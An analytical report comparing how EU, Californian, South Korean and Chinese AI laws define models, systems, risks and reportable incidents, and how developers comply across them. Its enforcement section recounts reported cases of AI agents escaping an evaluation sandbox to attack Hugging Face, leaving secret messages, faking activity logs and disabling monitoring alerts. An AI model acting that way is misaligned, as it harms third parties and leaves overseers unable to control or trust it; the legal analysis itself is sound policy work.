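The model company's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the software company's main duties do not begin until 2 December 2027. For those 28 months, the law requires more documentation of the model than of the product that scores applicants.

If the tool rates women's applications lower, the software company has to deal with the problem, even though the bias may come from training data that only the model's provider has seen. Some supporters of stronger rules want the provider to do more, since it knows most about the training. But as Lenhart and colleagues explain, a provider may not foresee every high-risk use of its model. It would also probably have to train or tune a separate version for each use, which would no longer be general-purpose.

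The documentation duty is a compromise between these positions, but it doesn't cover providers of free, open-source models unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission reasons that the public can already inspect such a model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The software company's duties stay the same, so the company may itself have to investigate the model.

Small changes to the facts can move duties from one company to another:

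- **The software company fine-tunes the model.** Under the one-third rule, this will rarely make it the provider of a new model. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on a billion tokens of past applications would use about 0.005% of the original compute. The company would need nearly 7 trillion tokens to cross the line. If it did, its documentation would have to cover only the modification.
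- **The model company makes the tool itself.** It then has both sets of duties. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the 2026 amendments redrew the limits of the EU AI Office's power to supervise such combinations.
- **Both companies are outside the EU.** If the software company sells the tool in the EU, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market too. The model company is its provider unless it clearly prohibited use in the EU. If it did prohibit this, the software company takes on the duties for the model, including a summary of training content that it may know nothing about.
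- **An employer builds a model only for its own use.** The Commission counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. Screening its own job applicants would probably qualify.

The rule that can make an employer a provider for using a chatbot in hiring could also apply to schools. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a general-purpose language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would become the provider, and either would struggle to document how the model works.

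### Where the model ends and the system begins

This division of duties assumes that people can tell the model from the rest of the product. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". This gap is common. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

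Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions influenced the EU's. In the OECD's 2019 work, a model was a representation of the world outside the system, much as a map represents the roads for a navigation program, which then chooses the route. A language model does not obviously represent anything in this way, and it produces the answer itself. By 2024 the OECD had broadened "model" to include such cases, and Sun and colleagues count five different senses of the word in a single document from that year.

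The OECD had said that its definition of an AI system intentionally did not settle who was responsible for what. The EU adopted much of the definition's wording in a law that assigns those responsibilities.

Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition for today's neural networks. The model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Applied to the ranking tool, their test gives these results:

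| Part of the ranking tool | Model or system? |
|---|---|
| The language model's parameters | Model |
| A small add-on of extra parameters, trained on past applications | Model |
| Standing instructions on how to score applicants | System |
| A database of job descriptions that the tool searches | System |
| A setting that controls how much the answers vary | System |
| A filter that blocks comments about an applicant's age | Depends on whether the filter has trained parameters |

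Under this test, the software company could completely change the tool's scores by rewriting the standing instructions, and this would not count as modifying the model. It would be responsible for the result as the system's provider. This seems right, because the software company controls the instructions and the model company may never see them.

The filter is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues' test suggests that a trained filter may be part of the model, but elsewhere they describe output filters as parts of the system. The simplest solution is to treat a trained filter as a second model within the same system, since it can do its job alone and their definition allows a system to contain several models.

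The line between model and system matters because the EU's Code of Practice lists filters among the ways to reduce a model's systemic risk. A provider can therefore meet a duty about the model by adding a filter outside it.

AI companies have not used "model" and "system" consistently either. OpenAI called its safety documentation for GPT-3 a "model card" and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes filters in the finished product.

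The Commission's guidelines instead address when a model remains the same model over time. Under them, everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts is part of one lifecycle, so the provider's later versions are not new models. Sun and colleagues want the Commission to add a definition of the model's parts, which it could do without amending the Act. They don't claim to have settled when another company's changes create a new model. They also recommend abandoning the boundary if it stops matching who controls what, which is sensible because companies increasingly assemble AI agents from many models and tools.

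### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Few jurisdictions have copied the EU's approach. Schwab and colleagues examined general-purpose AI rules in nineteen countries and the EU, choosing places that are influential in AI policy but have no frontier developer. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They counted a definition only if the document actually defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI.

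Of the 101 documents included, 58% defined no such class. The rest contained 52 definitions across seventeen jurisdictions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Fifteen of the seventeen relied on a written description, the type of content produced, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also used capability thresholds such as training compute, and gave an authority the power to designate a model.

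Definitions were rarest in binding law. Only five of twenty binding documents had one: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions are most precise "where precision carries the least consequence".

That criticism is partly unfair. The study includes rules aimed at particular harms, such as AI voice cloning, if they explicitly extend to AI-generated material. A ban on using a cloned voice for fraud can work without a definition of general-purpose AI. A missing definition is a bigger problem when a law imposes duties on model developers, because they need to know whether their models are covered.

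The researchers also scored each definition against six features, including scale, variety of tasks and use as a foundation for other systems, and only the EU's definitions had all six. But they acknowledge that they built the list partly from the AI Act, and they warn against generalising from their sample, which was not random. The study is better evidence of how differently these twenty jurisdictions define their terms than of which ones define them well.

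The line between model and system is unclear in many of the definitions too. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the study that separates the two in binding law.

### China's terms

China's main national rules from 2022 and 2023 are organised by type of technology and service, using the terms "algorithmic recommendation", "deep synthesis" (which includes AI-made faces and voices) and "generative AI". The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, define generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can produce content such as text, images, audio and video. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry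 out a security assessment and register their algorithms. None of these rules uses a compute threshold.

The model that writes songs is therefore generative AI in China, and the Interim Measures apply if a company offers it to the public there. In the EU, it is probably too narrow to be a general-purpose model. An employer's private model for screening applicants could fall under the EU rules but not the Chinese measures, which don't cover purely internal use.

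Chinese courts have also had to separate a model from the product built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had used another company's language model and argued that they had not given it the ability to write sexual content. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the developers had added, including the standing instructions and how they had set up the safety limits. It applied ordinary criminal law and did not need a statutory definition of "model" or "system".

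## Where terms do not match between laws, and what that costs

A company that works in several countries has to translate between these laws. The translation can go wrong when one word has two meanings, two words mean nearly the same thing, two terms overlap only in part, or a term has no counterpart.

### Four kinds of mismatch

South Korea and the EU both use the term "high-impact", but the EU uses it for the capabilities of the most advanced models, and South Korea uses it for systems that can significantly affect people in sensitive areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of South Korea's AI Basic Act, lists ten of these areas, including the assessment of school pupils, and allows more to be added by decree. Under the Korean definition, a simple program that grades schoolchildren can therefore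 be high-impact, while one of the world's most capable models is not if people use it only to write poems. A company that keeps a single list of its "high-impact" products for both places will get it wrong for at least one of them.

The term "high-risk" created a less obvious problem before Colorado repealed its 2024 law. The EU and Colorado categories both included software that ranks job applicants, so a lawyer who treated them as equivalent would often have been right. The categories differed in less common cases, such as when a recruiter asks a general chatbot for a ranking, and people are less likely to notice such differences when the categories usually match.

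Different terms for nearly the same thing cause less trouble, but a reader can overlook the small differences. California requires a "frontier AI framework" and the EU's Code of Practice a "Safety and Security Framework". In both, a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's "frontier model" also resembles South Korea's "high-performance AI", a common English name for systems above the Korean compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) defines high-performance AI by compute, at 10^26 operations or more. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that the system must use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to safety and basic rights. A developer that read only the compute figure would assume that the Korean duties applied to all its frontier models.

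The EU's "systemic risk" and California's "catastrophic risk" overlap only in part. Harmful manipulation counts in the EU but not in California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by autonomous AI among the risks that large developers must manage under California's SB 53. None of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice always requires signatories to assess matches this exactly. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to extort money from companies and leaves it to work unsupervised. Its conduct is on California's list, but humans have not lost control of it in the ordinary sense, because it is doing what its user wants. Under the Code, the provider might have to identify this as an additional systemic risk. An assessment written for one law may therefore leave out something that the other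 requires.

The EU's "deployer" has no counterpart in SB 53. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine points out that a company that sends requests to a frontier model through an API is not training one, so SB 53 is very unlikely to apply to it. A bank that uses AI to screen job applicants has duties as a deployer in the EU but no equivalent duties under SB 53. California's civil-rights rules on automated hiring can still apply to the bank's screening.

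### The terms side by side

| Term | What it classifies | What triggers it | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (California SB 53) | Model | More than 10^26 operations | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Model | High-impact capabilities (presumption above 10^25 operations), or designation | Provider |
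| High-performance AI (South Korea) | System | At least 10^26 operations, cutting-edge technology and significant risk | AI business operator |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Model | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Provider |
| High-risk AI system (EU) | System | Intended purpose, or role in a regulated product | Mainly the provider, also the deployer |
| High-risk AI system (Colorado 2024, repealed) | System | A substantial role in a consequential decision | Developer and deployer |
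| High-impact AI (South Korea) | System | Use in a listed area, with a possible significant effect | Businesses that develop AI or offer products using it |
| High-impact AI (US agency memo) | An agency's use of AI | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agency |

The EU and South Korea use similar criteria to classify AI systems as "high-risk" and "high-impact" respectively, but an employer that buys a tool for ranking applicants probably has duties only under the EU law.

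### One developer in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $5 billion has trained a language model using 3×10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it in the EU, California and South Korea.

The developer can use the same compute records everywhere. South Korea's draft guidelines of September 2025 allowed methods of estimating compute similar to the EU's, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The totals may differ because the laws don't all count the same operations, but a model this large is far above the EU threshold and probably above the other two.

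In the EU and California, that is normally enough to classify the model. In South Korea, the developer must also judge whether the model meets the further conditions on technology and risk, and whether any of its services are high-impact AI. If it has no address there, it must appoint a local representative. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives three alternative thresholds for this duty, and the developer meets the first, total revenue above 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million).

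The safety framework is the easiest document to share between regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the company's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. One text can serve both purposes because the two regimes call for much the same content: how the developer identifies severe risks, tests its models, adds safeguards and protects model weights.

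To make the text fit both laws, OpenAI had to use "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, a meaning the word has in neither law. Its definition mentions risks of more than 50 deaths but omits serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. The definition is open-ended, so the omission may have no legal effect, but a company that merges two definitions can easily change a threshold by accident. Although the text is shared, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

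OpenAI names only the Californian and EU rules as ones the framework is designed to meet. Our imaginary developer could probably reuse much of such a document in South Korea, because the Korean ministry mapped its drafts to the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST. But the mapping only identifies which provisions correspond, and does not commit the ministry to accept a document written for the EU. The Korean decree does recognise substantially similar measures taken under "other laws", but that rule concerns high-impact AI, and it is unclear whether foreign laws count.

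The developer can also reuse much of its risk assessment. If it tests whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon, it can report the same result under each law. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the information in Anthropic's voluntary risk reports appears broadly consistent with what both California and the EU's Code require. Conclusions are harder to reuse than test results. A finding that a model poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53 is no evidence about manipulation, which the developer has to assess separately for the EU. Methods for assessing manipulation are immature, and OpenAI describes its own approach as exploratory.

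The schedules and recipients differ too. Under SB 53, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. For the EU, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. The Korean drafts required developers to submit safety results within three months of confirmation and every year after that. In a later year with no incidents, new models or major changes, a developer on these schedules would send four summaries to California, consider two updates for the EU and make one filing in South Korea, drawing partly on the same evidence.

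Some documents, such as the notification that the developer must send to the European Commission, have little or no use elsewhere. If the developer offers a high-impact service in South Korea, such as loan screening, it needs an explanation plan covering the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. The public summary of training content that the EU requires would help with the overview but not with explaining why the system rejected a loan.

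Reuse can also work in one direction only. The Code of Practice generally requires independent outside evaluators to test a new model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find suitable experts. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A developer can therefore cite an evaluation done for the EU in its Californian report, but truthfully disclosing in that report that it used no outside evaluators would not usually satisfy the Code.

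Using one document for both laws also carries a legal risk. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it adds a promise to satisfy the EU, California's Attorney General might try to enforce that promise too, at least where it concerns catastrophic risk. OpenAI reduces this risk by limiting some promises to models subject to the EU AI Act. One of these is a promise to update a report when the grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. A less careful developer might instead keep the whole document vague.

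### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

OpenAI's shared framework reflects a wider agreement about what developers should do. In August 2026, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks. Six were state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and a legislative proposal by Anthropic.

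All nine called for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess risks and reduce them. They disagreed about scope in four respects:

- **Companies.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and operators of large computing clusters.
- **Models.** Most of the American bills use high thresholds for compute, cost or revenue. The EU's compute threshold is lower, and the Commission can designate smaller models.
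- **Risks.** All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation.
- **Harms.** The current American bills require more than 50 or 100 deaths (SB 53 also counts serious injuries) or $1 billion in damage. The EU also considers harm to fundamental rights and the environment.

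The sample makes the agreement look broader than it is. State legislators borrowed from one another's bills, so the six similar bills were not independent decisions, and only three of them had become law. The comparison leaves out South Korea's AI Basic Act and all Chinese rules. General terms also make agreement easier to find, since two laws can both require a "risk assessment" even if only one covers manipulation. Still, the finding fits the example of the developer, which could reuse its methods and test results more easily than its conclusions about which risks a law covers.

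### Has anyone measured the cost?

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of these mismatches. CSIS discusses the compliance burden but gives no figure. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when one country classifies a system as low risk and another as high risk, companies face duplicated assessments and barriers to trade. They expect small and medium-sized companies to suffer most, but they do not measure any of these effects.

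ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the Korean act's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that its reporting rules focus on process instead of performance. Those burdens would remain even if every country used the same words. To measure the cost of mismatched terms, a study would have to separate the cost of a duty itself, such as paying outside evaluators, from the extra cost of checking, translating and refiling because two laws describe the duty differently.

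That extra cost is probably small for a company that can spend over $100 million to train a model. It may matter more to a smaller firm that sells hiring software in several countries, since the laws on high-risk uses have no $500 million revenue threshold. Compliance work may also delay launches. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises companies to assess compliance before they launch a product in South Korea.

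Mismatched terms also lead to mistakes, even by specialists. SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but CSIS describes the law as covering only models from developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A small developer that relied on CSIS's comparison would miss those duties. CSIS and Fine also wrongly explain FLOP as operations per second.

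### Following the strictest law everywhere

A developer might try to avoid the problem by following the strictest law everywhere. The law firm Freshfields gives this approach some support, since it considers companies that comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models "well-positioned" to meet California's. Penalties are another reason to start with the EU. Its maximum fine for most violations is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $150 million for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and South Korea's is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

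But no law is the strictest in every respect. Illinois requires an independent audit. California emphasises published documents, while the EU, according to Freshfields, relies more on submissions to regulators. South Korea can require a local representative. The developer would have to combine the most demanding parts of every law and still file separately with each authority. It would also apply EU duties to models that California deliberately excluded, such as one trained with 4×10^25 operations. Large developers can afford to do more than a law requires, as OpenAI's shared framework partly does, but even they have to understand every law to tell which rule is strictest.

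### Wording or policy?

Many of the differences would remain even if the laws shared a vocabulary, because legislators chose them. A difference is only one of wording if two legislatures could adopt the same term without changing anyone's duties.

The confusion between South Korea's "high-impact AI" and the EU's "high-impact capabilities" is purely a problem of wording. South Korea could prevent it by renaming its category, without changing the duties of Korean businesses. The difference between California's "catastrophic risk" and the EU's "systemic risk" is a matter of policy. If California adopted the EU's term but kept its own definition, developers there would still not have to assess manipulation, and the shared name would only make the difference harder to see, as happened with "high-risk" in Colorado. California's legislators could remove the difference only by deciding that manipulation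 belongs in the law. SB 53 also leaves out deployers as a matter of policy, because it regulates a technology instead of its applications. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* treats that choice as a difference in regulatory strategy.

It is sometimes unclear whether a difference between laws is deliberate. The EU has detailed rules on how to count compute when a developer distils one model into another, and SB 53 has none. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, but the final text does not. CSIS suggests that legislators realised such a rule would miss other techniques for making small, powerful models. California's omission could be similarly deliberate or an oversight. If it is an oversight, a shared counting method would help developers without requiring California or the EU to change its threshold.

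The argument from policy therefore holds for most differences in scope, but is a poor reason to leave the wording alone. Legislators who disagree about manipulation can still use the same words for the risks they all want to cover, which would make their disagreement easier to find.

### Does the EU change products or only paperwork?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, which often happens because global companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. If this happens with AI, mismatched terms will matter less to large developers, because they will build to the EU's standard regardless of the terms other laws use.

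Companies' documents have moved towards the EU's list of risks. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it also listed harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers manipulation too, and addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a phrase used in the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter call it a possible starting point for global standards.

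Other evidence suggests that much of the change is in paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, from its voluntary policy in February 2026. Its compliance framework covers all of them, so the two documents can cover different risks. The removal doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores cyber risk, because it also studies cybersecurity outside the voluntary policy. Google DeepMind has no separate compliance framework, and a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI tentatively welcomes this in the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

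CSIS argues that American and European rules developed together, and doubts that EU influence explains the similarities between the laws. Executive Order 14110 gave both sides a reference point for compute thresholds, and many of the same people and companies took part in both processes. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto.

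Companies' own practices also influenced the rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company frameworks with the Code and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. That alignment doesn't establish who influenced whom, because the early company frameworks helped shape the regulation. Joint development is a good explanation for the shared core of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but a weaker one for manipulation. None of the American bills in the comparison includes manipulation, so EU influence is the likelier reason it appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents.

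To show that the EU had changed products, someone would need to find a developer that altered a model or its safeguards worldwide because of an EU rule. This is most likely when compliance requires changing the model itself, because training a second version for Europe would be expensive. Varying filters, monitoring and release dates by country costs less. OpenAI expects that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so it could meet the EU's most distinctive requirement without changing its models elsewhere.

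## Enforcement: applying the terms to a real incident

Each of these laws has its own definition of the events that developers must report to the authorities. A developer can take its time preparing one safety framework for several jurisdictions, as OpenAI did, but after an accident it has only days to work out which definitions the accident meets.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53's term is "critical safety incident". In the text published by AGORA, the act lists four kinds:

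1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

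One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds. The second requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. Legislators narrowed the list shortly before they passed the bill by limiting some kinds to events that result in harm.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's deception of its developer does not meet this definition unless it leads to one of these results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions, including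 the OECD's, likewise depend on harm that has already happened.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied its definition of a safety incident to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act adopts California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline. In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models report incidents to the EU AI Office, while providers and deployers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

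| Rules | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State oversight office |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
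| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | National authorities |

Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's computers for an afternoon, and a patient dies. The developer would have 72 hours to report the death in New York, 10 days under the EU's Code and 15 days in California, unless other patients were still in danger.

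### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

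SB 53 very probably covers the models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. A model does not have to be on sale to be a frontier model, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use.

The harm is harder to fit into the act. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of the agents. The agents' conduct matches the definition of catastrophic risk, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. But access to five datasets falls far short of $1 billion in damage, so the second kind doesn't apply either.

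That leaves deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique to undermine monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test and that the break-in didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The act provides no way to measure such an increase.

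OpenAI could also point out that it was running an evaluation. The law has an exception for evaluations, but it applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but on the most natural reading it doesn't, because OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. A court could still read "this behavior" in the exception more loosely, to include whatever a model does after its developer has switched off its safeguards and told it to hack.

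California's officials concluded that the break-in was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings about the faked logs came out later that month. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the agents' deception was reportable.

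If the officials are right, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July anyway, and a spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. If the officials are wrong, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, so its deadline was 5 August at the latest.

An incident made public in October may be a stronger example of the fourth kind. OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work at the time, the evaluation exception would not apply, but whether they used deception and how much they increased the risk would still be open to dispute. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported the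 matter to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's final text largely supports him. It would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents included a covered model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, as it could under SB 53, but SB 1047 had no exception for evaluations.

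### The same break-in under the EU's rules

In the EU, the first question is whether the models were on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market there, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applied to it as a systemic-risk model. The unreleased model is a harder case. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its agents carried out a real attack. The Commission could also argue that the unreleased model was a later version of one already on the market, since its guidelines treat such versions as the same model.

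The evaluation therefore matters in both places, but California's exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, while the EU's depends on whether the model had reached the market.

Two of the Act's four harms might apply. If the datasets contained personal data about people in the EU, the intrusion may have infringed data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The damage to Hugging Face might also count as serious harm to property, but the definition sets no minimum amount.

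The Code of Practice fits the break-in much better. Its five-day reporting deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code, and under it had to report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved, which means by 26 July at the latest. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, and it is unsettled whether a signatory that misses this deadline breaks the law or only a voluntary promise.

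The duty would also have been hard to enforce because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. The Commission might still be able to act if a failure to report continued past that date.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, Bonta writes of "advanced AI models" and "loss-of-control incidents" instead of using SB 53's terms, "frontier model" and "critical safety incident".

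SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of another statute. Two of SB 53's other duties fit Bonta's allegations better than its definition of an incident does. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

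The older laws are easier to use. To rely on SB 53's rule about misleading statements, Bonta would have to connect what OpenAI said with catastrophic risk or with its framework, and OpenAI could defend any reasonable statement made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he would only have to show that OpenAI misled the public about ordinary security. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a list of harms. According to Boone, Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

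Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which equals 400 of these penalties. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person affected or each misleading message, which could make the total very large.

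OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Other states had already turned to general law. In August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They cited possible breaches of state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Pennsylvania joined them, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania is among the three states with a frontier AI law, so their officials had no special definition of an incident to apply.

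### Allegations under SB 53 itself

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

A private group can make such an accusation, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The law firm O'Melveny notes that these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

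Legislators have had trouble telling whether the act is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a state receives no incident reports, it can't easily tell whether there were no reportable incidents or developers failed to report them.

### What incident definitions tend to miss

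The break-in exposed a weakness that *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) had described using the laws as they stood in April. The researchers designed eight criteria to decide whether an AI incident needs international attention, such as whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders. They applied the criteria to ten documented cases, some only alleged. Five called for international coordination and two for an alert, and the researchers discarded the other three. They then used the exercise to identify four problems with existing rules, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

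Most of the rules apply only after harm is confirmed. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what the person did next. Public health authorities don't wait for confirmed harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues identify SB 53's deception category as the only trigger in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

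They slightly overstate what SB 53 covers by adding property damage to its category for stolen or altered weights, which includes only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model's weights and cost the developer $5 billion, but nobody was hurt, that category would not apply.

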